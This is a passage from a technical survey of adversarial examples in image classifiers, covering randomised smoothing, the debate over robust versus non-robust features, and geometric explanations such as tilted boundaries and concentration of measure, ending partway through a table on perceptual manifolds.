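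At the usual ℓ∞ budgets, the new ensembles gave almost the same scores as AutoAttack. They were 0.2 points weaker on average over the 13 networks and never differed by as much as a point. They did better under ℓ2 budgets, where they lowered robust accuracy by 1.5 points on average. The largest drop, from 20.3% to 15.5%, was for an ImageNet network trained against ℓ∞ perturbations. Scores for four CIFAR-10 networks trained against ℓ2 perturbations changed by at most 0.1 points.

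When Scionis and colleagues varied the ℓ2 budget, rankings changed much more than scores. Of the 20 CIFAR-10 networks, 17 moved by five places or more.

The close ℓ∞ agreement is good evidence that AutoAttack is not missing easily found adversarial examples on these networks, but the two tests are not independent, because the new ensembles include a minimum-norm version of APGD, the method behind two of AutoAttack's four attacks. The ensembles also contain only white-box gradient attacks, and Scionis and colleagues warn that they cannot faithfully evaluate defences that mask gradients. An ensemble like this might well have failed to reveal the weakness in CrossMax too.

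### Proof by adding noise

Only a proof can rule out attacks that nobody has thought of. Some methods track the set of permitted images through the network layer by layer and compute limits on how much each logit can change. These limits tend to become too loose to be useful as networks get larger. Randomised smoothing avoids this problem by using only the network's outputs.

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, turned an ordinary classifier f into a smoothed classifier g. To classify an image x, g adds Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to every pixel value, asks f for a label, and repeats this many times with fresh noise. Its answer is the most common label. If f returns the top class with probability at least p_A, and every other class with probability at most p_B, then no perturbation with an ℓ2 length below R can change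 the answer of g, where

R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

The function Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.1) is −1.28.

The formula holds because moving an image slightly moves its whole cloud of noisy copies by the same distance, so most copies of the altered image could also have come from the original. Of all the possible functions f that classify 90% of the original cloud correctly, the worst has a flat decision boundary at right angles to the direction in which the attacker moves the image. The cloud's centre is then 1.28σ from the boundary, and the attacker has to move the image that far before half the cloud crosses it.

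If σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, then R = 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28) = 0.64. A perturbation of length 0.5 would lower the top class's probability to 61% at worst, so g would still give the same answer.

A radius of 0.64 is much smaller than the usual ℓ∞ budget requires. On CIFAR-10, that budget allows changes with ℓ2 lengths of up to about 1.74. To cover those at σ = 0.5, f would have to label 99.975% of the noisy copies correctly. More noise increases the radius for a given p_A, but it makes the pictures harder to classify, which lowers p_A.

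Nobody can compute p_A exactly for a large network. Cohen and colleagues estimated it from 100,000 noisy copies of each image and used a lower limit, chosen so that the chance of a given certificate being wrong was at most 0.1%. Even if all 100,000 copies received the same label, that limit would be 0.99993, so the certified radius could not exceed about 3.8σ. Classifying an image takes fewer copies than certifying it, but Zhang and colleagues still give 1,000 as a typical number, whereas an ordinary network needs only a single pass.

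Certified accuracy is the share of test images that g classifies correctly with a radius of at least a given size. On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues reached 49% at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5. In 2022, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues raised this to 71% by removing the noise with a diffusion model, a type of image generator, before passing the picture to an ordinary classifier. These figures are for a very different budget from the best scores under attack, though the percentages are close. An attacker who spreads an ℓ2 length of 0.5 evenly over 150,528 pixel values can change each one by only a third of a brightness level, while the usual ℓ∞ budget for ImageNet allows four.

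A certificate also doesn't cover perturbations outside its radius. A small rotation, a sticker or a smooth change in lighting can change the image by far more than 0.5. *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021) cites the Shadow Attack, which Ghiasi and colleagues designed against certified defences. It makes smooth, natural-looking changes larger than the certified radius, searching for an altered image that receives both a wrong label and a large certificate. That certificate is mathematically correct, since small changes to the altered image would not change its label, but it would mislead a user who took it as a sign that the label was right.

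## Do classifiers rely on real patterns that people cannot see?

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) proposed that adversarial examples exist, and transfer between networks, because standard networks learn faint patterns in photographs that help predict the label, and attackers alter those patterns. On this account, a perturbation that changes a network's answer from "dog" to "frog" adds a pattern that real photographs of frogs contain, even though people cannot see it.

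Standard training rewards a network only for accuracy. People recognise a cat by its ears and tail, but standard training does not favour these over any other pattern that predicts the label equally well. Two networks trained on similar photographs would tend to learn the same patterns, which would explain why adversarial examples made for one often fool the other. Fixing flaws in the training process would not remove this vulnerability, since the network would already be doing what training rewards.

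### Useful, robust and non-robust features

Ilyas and colleagues defined their terms for a problem with two classes, where the label y is +1 or −1. A feature is any function f that turns an image into a number, such as a measure of how furry the picture looks. They scaled each feature to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1 over the dataset. The product y·f(x) is positive when the sign of the feature agrees with the label, which gives three definitions:

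- A feature is ρ-useful if the average of y·f(x) is at least ρ, for some ρ above zero.
- It is γ-robustly useful if the average of [ min over permitted δ of y·f(x + δ) ] is at least γ, for some γ above zero.
- It is useful but non-robust if the first average is clearly positive and the second is negative.

An attacker who stays within the budget can therefore make a non-robust feature point to the wrong class on average, not just hide it. A larger budget can reverse more features, so whether a feature is robust depends partly on the budget.

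*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) had already described an artificial dataset with both kinds of feature. Each example has one strong feature, which equals the label y with probability 0.95 and has the opposite sign otherwise. It also has many weak features, each drawn from a bell curve with mean ηy and standard deviation 1.

Suppose there are 10,000 weak features and η is 0.02. A single weak feature has the correct sign only 50.8% of the time. Averaging all of them leaves the mean at 0.02y but shrinks the standard deviation to 1/√10,000, or 0.01. The mean is then two standard deviations from zero, so the average has the correct sign 97.7% of the time.

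If an attacker shifts every weak feature by 0.04 towards the wrong class, the mean of their average moves to −0.02y, and the average's accuracy falls to 2.3%. The same shift moves the strong feature from 1 to 0.96, so its sign stays the same.

| | Accuracy | Accuracy after a shift of 0.04 | Usefulness | Usefulness after the shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong feature | 95% | 95% | 0.90 | 0.86 |
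| Average of the weak features | 97.7% | 2.3% | 0.89 | −0.89 |

The best possible classifier for unaltered data uses both sources and is right about 99.2% of the time. Under the same attack, its accuracy drops below 10% because it gives the weak features most of the weight. Tsipras and colleagues proved that, on their dataset, any classifier with an error rate of e on unaltered data has an accuracy of at most 19e under a shift of at least 2η. A classifier that is right 99% of the time on unaltered data can therefore be right at most 19% of the time under such a shift, however much data it learns from.

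They also compared standard and adversarial training for a linear classifier when the weak features are at least twice as strong as in this example. Standard training gave over 99% clean accuracy and under 1% robust accuracy. The adversarially trained classifier relied on the strong feature and scored 95% on both. This agrees with the formula for linear classifiers, in which adversarial training shrinks the weights on features smaller than the budget.

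### Training on images stripped of non-robust features

The artificial dataset shows that non-robust features could explain adversarial examples, but not that photographs contain any. Nobody can list the features of a photograph and delete some of them, so Ilyas and colleagues used an adversarially trained network as a filter. They assumed that it relied mostly on robust features, and built a new CIFAR-10 training set as follows:

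1. Train a ResNet-50 adversarially, with an ℓ2 budget of 0.5.
2. Take a training image x with its label y, and a second training image chosen at random.
3. Change the second image by gradient descent, over 1,000 steps, until the network's last internal layer responds to it nearly as it responds to x.
4. Give the result the label y, and repeat for every training image.
5. Train a new network on these images in the standard way, and test it on ordinary test images.

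Any feature that the robust network does not use should keep its value from the random second image. Since that image is unrelated to y, these features should not help predict the new label. As a control, the researchers repeated the procedure with a standard network as the filter.

| Training method and images | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, ℓ2 budget 0.25 | Robust accuracy, ℓ2 budget 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
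| Standard, original images | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial, original images | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |
| Standard, images filtered by the robust network | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| Standard, images filtered by the standard network | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |

The network in the third row gained some robustness without training on adversarial examples, so the training data must affect how vulnerable a network becomes. Ilyas and colleagues got similar results when the new network had a different architecture from the one that filtered the images. This means the images did not simply encode the filtering network's weights.

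However, networks trained on the filtered images were much less robust than the network used to filter them, and later tests found even less robustness. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, filtered images using a network trained against ℓ∞ perturbations. A network trained on these images in the standard way kept only 3.52% accuracy under AutoAttack at 4/255. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, measured 2.0% accuracy at 8/255, compared with 61.6% for an adversarially trained network. Both tests allowed larger perturbations than the original one, so they do not contradict its results, but they make it doubtful that filtering the data can replace adversarial training. Crawford and colleagues also concluded that the filtered images still contain non-robust features.

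### Training on images with the wrong labels

The second experiment tested the opposite case, in which only non-robust features could help:

1. Train a standard network on the original images.
2. Choose a wrong class t for each training image.
3. Run 100 steps of PGD to make the network classify the image as t, within an ℓ2 budget of 0.5 for CIFAR-10.
4. Label the altered image t.
5. Train a new network from scratch on the altered images, and test it on ordinary test images with their correct labels.

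A perturbation of length 0.5, spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 picture, changes each value by about two brightness levels out of 255. To a person, the new training set looks like the old one with the wrong labels. Ilyas and colleagues made one version with random labels and another in which each class received the label of the next class in the list, so every dog was labeled "frog" and every cat "deer". They also used an ℓ2 budget of 3 on Restricted ImageNet, which groups some ImageNet classes into nine broad ones such as "dog" and "bird".

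| Training set | CIFAR-10 test accuracy | Restricted ImageNet test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Adversarial images, random labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Adversarial images, each labelled as the next class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

In the last row's training set, every image has a label that looks wrong to a person, and the errors are consistent: pictures of dogs are always labelled "frog". A network that learned the visible shapes would call a test photograph of a dog a "frog" and score close to zero. The network trained on this set instead labelled 43.7% of the CIFAR-10 test images correctly, over four times the rate of random guessing. No training image of a frog was labelled "frog", so the network must have learned to recognise frogs from perturbations added to pictures of dogs.

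If those perturbations had exploited only quirks in the first network's weights, the second network would have learned patterns that ordinary photographs do not contain, and it would have scored poorly on the test set. The patterns also predicted labels for new photographs, so they are unlikely to be accidents of the training images.

Ilyas and colleagues then trained five architectures on the relabelled images to see whether the same patterns could explain transfer. The more an architecture learned from these images, the more often the first network's adversarial examples fooled it. This fits the explanation, but five architectures are a small sample, and a correlation cannot prove that shared patterns cause transfer.

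### Could visible features have leaked in?

In 2019, the online journal *Distill* published comments on these experiments and replies to them. One comment, *Robust Feature Leakage* (Goh, 2019), questioned the version with random labels. Suppose a robust feature is +1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and the attacker can shift it by 0.1. Random labels make its correlation with the label zero, but the attack then shifts it slightly towards each new label, which raises the correlation to 0.1. A network could use this weak correlation to learn to recognise cats by an ordinary visible feature. Goh estimated that such leakage could account for at least 23.5 of the 88 percentage points of accuracy.

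This objection applies much less to the version that shifts every label to the next class. If there are only two classes and the labels are swapped, the same feature has a correlation of −1 with the new label before the attack and −0.9 afterwards, so a classifier that relied on it would still give the wrong answer on test images. In *Discussion and Author Responses*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) replied that they had designed this version partly to rule out leakage. The 43.7% and 64.4% are therefore better evidence than the higher figures for random labels.

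Another commenter, Eric Wallace, suggested that the second network was merely copying the first, as in distillation. Engstrom and colleagues answered that the second network could not have copied the weights, because the result held across different architectures. They said that copying the features was what they had claimed, and that a network could only do well on real photographs this way if the copied features were useful there.

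Goh also found a weakness in the formal definitions, which can count a feature as useful and non-robust even when no part of it is both predictive and fragile. An example is the sum of a robust feature, such as the presence of ears, and a second quantity that is nearly zero in ordinary photographs but that a small perturbation can make very large. The sum is useful because ears are, and non-robust because an attacker can reverse it. Engstrom and colleagues accepted the point but argued that the experiment rules out such features as the explanation. PGD would change only the useless part, so the new network would learn to associate the ears with the wrong class and do badly on the test set.

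### Adversarial examples without features

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, constructed adversarial examples that seemed to contain no useful features at all. He attacked one CIFAR-10 network, f, while using ten others, f₁ to f₁₀, trained from different random starting weights. Each PGD step moved the image x′ so as to lower the sum of two losses:

loss(f, x′, wrong class) + average over i of loss(fᵢ, x′, correct class)

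The first term makes f give the wrong answer, and the second keeps the other ten networks' answers correct. A pattern that really occurs in photographs of the wrong class should affect all eleven networks, so the second term makes the attack less likely to use one. Nakkiran tested whether the resulting images fooled a newly trained network, and then repeated the relabelling experiment with each class shifted to the next. The table gives his results at 8/255.

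| Attack | Fools f | Fools a new network | After relabelling: correct label on test images | After relabelling: shifted label on test images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PGD | 99.6% | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Nakkiran's attack | 98.6% | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |

His images fooled the network they were designed to fool almost every time, but hardly ever fooled a new one. A network trained on them learned to match the visible shapes to the shifted labels, as a person would have. Adversarial examples like these come from flaws in one particular network, which researchers in this debate call "bugs".

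He also showed that a network can be vulnerable when the data contain no fragile pattern. He generated all-black and all-white images with slight pixel noise, and gave 10% of them the wrong label. A simple linear classifier can separate the two colours robustly. He trained a ResNet-18 on 10,000 of these images until it fitted 99.9% of them, including the wrong labels. A perturbation of 0.01 then changed its answer on almost every test image. The network had been robust after one pass through the data, and became vulnerable by memorising the wrong labels.

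Engstrom and colleagues replied that, despite the original paper's title, they had never meant to claim that all adversarial examples come from useful features. They claimed only that some do, so fixing the bugs would not make networks robust. Nakkiran's first result was that images that did not fool other networks also taught a new network nothing useful. Engstrom and colleagues would have predicted this, so they counted it as support for their account of transfer.

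The two sides therefore agreed on more than their papers' titles suggest. They still disagreed about how strongly networks prefer non-robust features when visible ones are also available. Engstrom and colleagues said that networks trained on their shifted labels followed the non-robust features more often. When Nakkiran repeated the experiment with ordinary PGD at 8/255, the network followed the visible shapes 40.4% of the time and the non-robust features 23.7%. With an ℓ2 budget of 2.5, it followed the visible shapes 27.3% of the time and the non-robust features 33.2%. The preference evidently depends on the details of the attack.

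Nakkiran also pointed out that the original experiment implies a practical attack, in which someone imperceptibly alters training images without changing their labels. By perturbing every picture of a dog towards "frog", and every other class in the same way, the attacker could make the trained network give systematically shifted answers on 43.7% of ordinary test images, going by the original CIFAR-10 figures.

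### Useful for what?

The philosophy paper *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) describes the *Distill* debate as one in which sceptics could not refute the findings and ended up extending them. That description is fair for the relabelling experiment, but less so for the claim in the original paper's title that adversarial examples are not bugs. The philosophy paper also discusses whether such features are "real" aspects of the world, a question that test accuracy alone cannot settle.

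Li and colleagues proposed a stricter test. A network can learn to associate any consistent mark with a label, however meaningless the mark is, as happens when someone plants a backdoor. They argued that a truly useful feature should also help networks trained for other purposes, and tried three training methods that use no labels:

- Contrastive learning trains a network to give matching descriptions to differently altered copies of one picture.
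- Masked image modelling trains it to fill in hidden parts of a picture.
- Diffusion training teaches it to remove noise.

They used these methods, and ordinary training with labels, to train networks on images filtered by a robust or a standard network. Then they trained a linear classifier on each trained network's internal description of the images and divided its accuracy by the accuracy the same method reached with the original images. On CIFAR-10, the lowest of the four ratios was 0.79 for robust features and 0.31 for non-robust ones. On Tiny-ImageNet, a 200-class dataset, non-robust features had a ratio of 0.65 under training with labels but 0.14 under diffusion training. The ratios for robust features were 0.88 and 0.86, respectively.

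Adversarial examples followed the same pattern. When made for a network trained with labels, they transferred well to other architectures trained with labels but poorly to networks trained by the other methods, even those with the same architecture. Li and colleagues concluded that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to one way of training, not real features.

Li and colleagues' results are good evidence that the patterns matter much less outside training with labels, but weaker evidence that the patterns are not real. Training without labels does little to make a network pick out a faint pattern when the visible picture is much stronger and, in the non-robust images, shows something else. The patterns still predicted the labels of photographs not used in training, so they must reflect some regularity in the dataset, though a narrow one that a network needs labels to use.

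### How common are adversarial bugs?

Both sides in 2019 accepted that adversarial examples can come from features or from bugs, but neither could sort a given collection of them. Crawford and colleagues tried to do this with an ensemble of four networks, which had the same architecture and training as the attacked network but different random starting weights. They compared the ensemble's average output on an original image with its output on the adversarial version:

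score = distance between the two outputs ÷ typical distance between ordinary images of the two classes

The distance used is Jensen–Shannon, a standard measure of how much two lists of probabilities differ. A score near 1 means the ensemble's output changed about as much as it would between real images of the two classes, so the attack probably altered a shared feature. A score near 0 indicates an adversarial bug, which affects hardly any network other than the one attacked.

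To test whether the distinction was meaningful, they applied random flips, crops, small rotations and colour changes to adversarial images made at 16/255. Training had included such changes, so features learned from the data should survive them. Ordinary PGD images kept their wrong label 95.1% of the time. Images made by Nakkiran's method kept it only 3.9% of the time, and 85.7% of them returned to their correct label.

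On CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a dataset of house numbers, a sizeable share of the successful attacks on standard networks at very small budgets were bugs. At larger budgets, most altered shared features. Adversarially trained networks resisted bugs well, but they lost their robustness once perturbations were large enough to change predictive features, at about 32/255 on CIFAR-10 and 16/255 on SVHN. Adversarial training thus seems both to remove bugs and to discourage fragile features. Crawford and colleagues also found that sharpness-aware minimisation, a training method that favours weights whose loss stays low when they change slightly, protected mainly against bugs.

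The score assumes that independently trained copies share only features of the data. Copies with the same architecture and training method could also share a weakness that comes from either of those, and the score would count it as a feature. Li and colleagues found poor transfer between training methods, which makes this a serious possibility. Crawford and colleagues describe the two kinds as the ends of a continuum and warn that the assumption may fail where training runs differ a lot. Their percentages are best read as estimates of how widely networks of one type share a weakness.

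### Non-robust features in medical images

Everyday photographs might contain unusual regularities, such as traces of how websites compress pictures. In *Useful Nonrobust Features Are Ubiquitous in Biomedical Images*, Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026) repeated the relabelling experiment on five sets of medical images, including microscope pictures of tissue, chest X-rays and CT scans. They altered each image by at most 4/255 per value, labelled it with a randomly chosen target class, and trained a new network on these images.

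The new networks did well above chance on all five sets of ordinary test images. Balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies for each class, was 59.24% on the tissue images, where guessing would give 11%, and 81.62% on chest X-rays, where guessing would give 50%. Visible features may have contributed to these results, because random target labels allow the leakage that Goh described. Mouton and colleagues therefore go too far in inferring that the networks must have used non-robust features alone. Shifting every label to the next class would have been a better test. Still, accuracy so far above chance on the tissue images makes it likely that non-robust features contributed.

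They also trained networks with TRADES to discourage the use of non-robust features. On the tissue images, this lowered balanced accuracy from 88.55% to 76.08%. But when the test images had artificial defects such as blur, noise or altered contrast, the TRADES network scored 45.78% and the standard one 24.89%. On defective retina scans, the TRADES network scored 60.90% and the standard one 27.72%. The chest X-rays were the exception, where the TRADES network did not do best on defective images.

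The patterns that helped on clean medical images therefore seem to become unreliable when image quality changes, even without an attacker. Mouton and colleagues used only 32-by-32-pixel images and one type of network. They did not train the standard networks to cope with the defects, which might have narrowed the gap. They also had no images from independent sources, such as another hospital, which would be a more realistic test.

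### Can invisible patterns mislead a network on ordinary photographs?

Most of this work treats non-robust features as helpful unless someone attacks the classifier. In *Natural Jammers*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue that these features can also cause errors on unaltered photographs. They ran a standard ResNet-50 and an adversarially trained one on the 50,000 images of the ImageNet validation set and grouped the images by which network classified them correctly.

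| | Robust network right | Robust network wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Standard network right | 33,071 (66.1%) | 5,002 (10.0%) |
| Standard network wrong | 2,140 (4.3%) | 9,787 (19.6%) |

Zhang and colleagues use the name "Jammed Set" for the 2,140 images that only the robust network classified correctly. These images make up about 18% of the standard network's errors. The standard network was still more accurate overall, since it alone was right on more than twice as many images.

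The researchers tested whether invisible detail was misleading the standard network by filtering out high frequencies, which carry the finest detail in a picture. The network's accuracy on the Jammed Set rose from 0% to 31.8%, but its accuracy on the images that both networks had classified correctly fell from 100% to 85.1%. Filtering every picture at this setting would therefore correct about 680 errors on jammed images and introduce about 4,900 errors on other images. Under slightly heavier filtering, accuracy on the images that only the standard network had classified correctly dropped to 23.7%, which suggests that most of those correct answers had depended on fine detail.

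The 31.8% is less impressive than it looks, because the standard network scores 0% on the Jammed Set by definition, so any alteration that changes some of its answers can only raise the score. Cropping 2% from the edges also removed about a third of the images from the set, but a similar number of new ones entered it. Zhang and colleagues interpret this as a lasting weakness that moves from image to image, but one would also expect it if many of these images lie close to a decision boundary, where any slight change can make a wrong answer right or a right answer wrong.

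In another test, Zhang and colleagues moved the fine detail of jammed images onto pictures that both networks had classified correctly. If the detail contained a misleading pattern that worked on any picture, as a universal perturbation does, the new pictures should have received the jammed images' wrong labels. Only 0.17% did, barely more than the 0.1% expected from choosing at random among 1,000 classes. When the researchers recombined a jammed image from its own parts, the wrong label returned 99.9% of the time, so the procedure was not destroying the effect. They conclude that the detail misleads the network only when it lines up with the shapes in its own picture. However, the receiving pictures were easy enough for both networks to classify correctly, and a misleading pattern might have had more effect on harder ones.

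## Does high-dimensional geometry make classifiers easy to fool?

An image classifier works in a space of thousands of dimensions, where distances and volumes behave in unfamiliar ways. Several explanations of adversarial examples are based on this geometry rather than on the patterns in photographs. They differ on whether better training could solve the problem.

### Is linearity enough?

Goodfellow and colleagues' linear argument explains why a chosen pattern does far more damage than random noise of the same strength, but not why that pattern can be so faint.

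Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, pointed out that a larger picture increases both the effect of the perturbation, w·δ, and the score of the image itself, w·x. If the weights and pixel values stay similar, the ratio between the two does not change. They tested this by enlarging MNIST 3s and 7s from 28 by 28 pixels to 200 by 200 and training a linear classifier on each size. Both classifiers had an error rate of 2.7%. Fooling them on 99% of the test digits took an ℓ2 perturbation of 4.6 for the small digits and 31 for the large ones. Both amount to a typical change of about 0.16 per pixel, so the attack was no less visible with 50 times as many dimensions.

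They also built a problem on which a linear classifier has no adversarial examples. Every image was 100 by 100 pixels, with random noise in the left half. The right half was black in one class and white in the other. The trained classifier ignored the noise and weighted all the pixels on the right about equally. To change its answer, an attacker had to shift the right half past grey, towards the other class's colour, at which point a person would change their answer too. Linearity alone is therefore not enough to produce adversarial examples.

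### Tilted boundaries

Tanay and Griffin proposed that adversarial examples arise when a decision boundary tilts until it lies close to the data. Suppose each image has two coordinates. The first is −1 for cats and +1 for dogs, and the second stays within 0.001 of zero for both. A classifier that uses only the first coordinate has its boundary at a distance of 1 from each class. Another classifier computes

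score = first coordinate + 100 × second coordinate

It gives the same answers on all ordinary images, because the second term never exceeds 0.1. But an attacker can change the classifier's answer from dog to cat by lowering the second coordinate by just over 0.01. The boundary has tilted along a direction in which the data hardly vary, so ordinary test images cannot reveal the problem.

Overfitting can cause such a tilt. Tanay and Griffin replaced 5% of the half-black and half-white images with pure noise and trained two linear classifiers on the resulting data. With suitable regularisation (a weight penalty), the classifier had nearly the same weights as before the noise was added. The classifier without regularisation fitted all the training images, including the noise, and its weight vector turned about 87° away from the line joining the averages of the two classes. Its adversarial perturbations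 were barely visible and looked like noise, much like those for deep networks.

They suggested that deep networks suffer from a non-linear version of this tilting, but did not test it on one. Their results also show that ordinary regularisation may not prevent it. When they rescaled the MNIST pixels before training, even the best-performing regularised classifiers had strongly tilted boundaries. Regularisation worked only when it applied to the pixel values directly, and a deep network transforms those values many times. *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* (2019) conjectures that adversarial training removes the tilt along directions of low variance. This would fit the way adversarial training shrinks a linear classifier's weights on small features.

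### A small error region near almost every point

A second geometric argument applies to any classifier that makes some errors, whatever the shape of its boundary. On an ordinary globe, a cap around the North Pole that covers 1% of the surface is far from most other places. A point on the equator is about 1.27 radii from the edge of the cap in a straight line. On a sphere in 500 dimensions, that distance is only about 0.10 radii, because nearly all the surface lies close to the equator, a property called concentration of measure.

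A cap is also the arrangement that keeps an error region of a given size as far as possible from the other points on average. If the errors are scattered or have any other shape, a typical point is at least as close to one. Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, used this fact to limit the average distance to the nearest error on a sphere of radius 1 in n dimensions:

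average distance ≲ Φ⁻¹(1 − error rate) / √n

Φ⁻¹ is the same bell-curve function as in randomised smoothing. With n = 500 and an error rate of 1%, the limit is 2.33/22.4, or about 0.10. Doubling the limit to 0.21 would require cutting the error rate to about 1 in 600,000.

"Adversarial Spheres" tested the argument that high-dimensional geometry makes classifiers easy to fool on an artificial problem with two classes. The points in each class lay on one of two concentric spheres, with radii of 1 and 1.3. The researchers trained a network with two hidden layers on 50 million points in 500 dimensions, and it made no errors on 20 million new ones. They then ran PGD from points on the inner sphere, projecting each step back onto the sphere so that every altered point still belonged to the inner class. The search found errors at an average distance of 0.18 from the starting point, while the closest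 two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

These adversarial examples lay within the data distribution, which contradicts the idea that they exist only where no real data occur. Gilmer and colleagues also trained 60 networks, using three designs and five sizes of training set. Whenever the error rate was high enough to measure, the average distance to an error was close to the theoretical limit, so the networks were about as robust on this problem as their error rates allowed.

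The limit does not apply to a classifier that makes no errors. One of the designs, a simple network that squares its internal values, learned to separate the spheres perfectly when it had unlimited training data. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) argues that a method based on distances between points can solve the problem almost perfectly with a modest amount of data. So the spheres show that rare errors can be close to almost every point, but not that such errors are unavoidable.

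### Do photographs meet the assumptions?

The sphere result assumes that the data are spread evenly in all directions. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, relaxed this assumption and proved a version for images with pixel values between 0 and 1. Take a class c to which the classifier assigns no more than half of all possible images. With a probability of at least

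1 − U · exp(−2πε²) / (2πε)

a random image from that class is either misclassified already or has an adversarial example within an ℓ2 distance of ε. The number U is the highest density of the class, compared with a density of 1 if its images were spread evenly over all possible pixel values. The theorem also requires the classifier to give every image a label. A classifier that could answer "don't know" might escape the guarantee, though an attacker could still push images into that category.

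The theorem's guarantee depends on U. For a class spread over all possible images, U is 1, and at ε = 1 the probability is above 99.9%. If the class instead fills only half the range of each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image, U is 2³⁰⁷², and the theorem guarantees nothing until ε exceeds about 18. That is a large perturbation, since two completely random images are only about 23 apart. Neighbouring pixels in photographs are also strongly correlated, which concentrates the images further. The theorem gives even weaker guarantees for the usual ℓ∞ budgets.

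Shafahi and colleagues concluded that the number of dimensions is not the main problem. They enlarged MNIST by replacing each pixel with a block of identical pixels, and proved that this leaves the best achievable robustness unchanged if the allowed ℓ2 perturbation grows in proportion to the image's width. Standard networks did become easier to fool on the larger digits, but the theorem implies that the cause was how the networks were trained. The researchers then compared MNIST at 56 by 56 pixels with CIFAR-10, which has about the same number of values per image. The CIFAR-10 networks were much easier to fool, with or without adversarial training. The researchers attributed this at least partly to the greater variety of the photographs, though comparing trained networks cannot measure the best robustness any classifier could achieve.

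Gilmer and colleagues found that networks trained on MNIST make errors much closer to the digits than geometry requires. They constructed a hypothetical error region that contained 1% of the digits but was 6.59 away from a digit on average. An ordinary convolutional network with an error rate of 0.7% had errors at an average distance of only 1.3. Another constructed region, along a direction of low variance, contained 0.01% of the digits but was only 0.084 away. A rare error region can therefore be very close to the digits because of its direction, as with a tilted boundary, even when the geometry of the data does not require it.

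Adversarial training provides further evidence that standard networks are not already as robust as their error rates allow. On the spheres, the networks could become substantially more robust only by making fewer errors. On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues made a network much more robust even though it then misclassified more unaltered images.

Human vision suggests that natural images impose no such limit at the usual budgets. The theorems apply to any way of labelling images, including a person's. People sometimes make mistakes, so if photographs were spread out like points on a high-dimensional sphere, faint perturbations should change people's answers too. Changes of 8/255 rarely seem to affect people's answers, yet they fool a standard network on every image. Tanay and Griffin challenged anyone worried about adversarial examples for humans to generate some. This evidence is strong but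 not conclusive, because nobody can compute the gradient of a person's answer and use it to search for the worst perturbation.

Concentration of measure may still matter for some kinds of data, but the textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) says that concentration alone probably does not explain practical adversarial examples.

### Fragile before training

The geometry of the network may matter more than the geometry of the data. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) proved that convolutional networks with random weights have adversarial examples, but did not show how to find them or prove that they lie at the smallest possible distance. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (Daniely and Mehalel, 2026) did both under certain conditions.

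They showed that, for a network with two classes, a single gradient step of fixed length changes the answer with at least 95% probability. The step's length does not grow with the number of input values, N, while the length of a typical input grows roughly as √N. The relative size of the perturbation therefore shrinks as 1/√N, up to a constant factor that the theorem does not specify.

The proof combines three facts about a random network, each of which holds with high probability:

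1. The output score is no larger than some constant a, so it doesn't start far from zero, where the answer changes.
2. The gradient of the score with respect to the input has a length of at least C.
3. Within a distance of 2a/C, the gradient changes by no more than C/3.

Moving that distance against the gradient therefore changes the score by at least (2a/C) × (2C/3) = 4a/3, which takes it past zero. The third fact means the network is nearly linear over such a short distance, so the proof supports part of Goodfellow and colleagues' argument, at least for random networks.

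The word "most" in the title refers to networks with random weights, not to trained image classifiers. The theorem requires a fixed number of layers, layers that do not widen too much from one to the next, and a smooth activation function, which each layer applies to its values. This excludes the common function ReLU, although Daniely and Mehalel expect a similar result to hold for it. An untrained network has not learned any correct labels, so the theorem shows only that its answer is easy to change. It suggests that networks start out fragile and that training would have to make them robust, but it does not prove that ordinary training fails to do so.

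### Perceptual manifolds

Salvatore and colleagues proposed that networks are easy to fool because they accept an enormous range of images as confident examples of each class. They define a network's perceptual manifold for a class c as the set of all images to which it gives that class with a probability above 90%:

PM = { x in [0, 1]ᴰ : p(c | x) > 0.9 }

Their program samples this set by starting from random noise and repeatedly moving the image in the direction that raises log p(c | x). It resets any pixel values that leave the range from 0 to 1. It stops as soon as the probability exceeds 90%, then starts again from new noise. They collected up to a million samples for each class and used two measures of how many dimensions the samples occupy.

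The first measure, the participation ratio, uses the variances λ of the samples along their main perpendicular directions:

participation ratio = (Σλᵢ)² / Σλᵢ²

If the samples vary equally in two directions and not at all in a third, the ratio is (1 + 1)²/(1² + 1²) = 2. If the three variances are 10, 1 and 1, the ratio is only 1.4, because most of the variance is in one direction.

The second measure, two nearest neighbours, divides each sample's distance to its second-closest neighbour by its distance to the closest. In d dimensions, half of these ratios should be below 2^(1/d). This threshold is 1.41 in two dimensions, 1.035 in 20 and 1.0014 in 500. The number of samples needed for a reliable estimate grows exponentially with d, so for high-dimensional manifolds the result is only a lower bound.

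| Images | Participation ratio | Two nearest neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs of one class | about 10 | about 20 |
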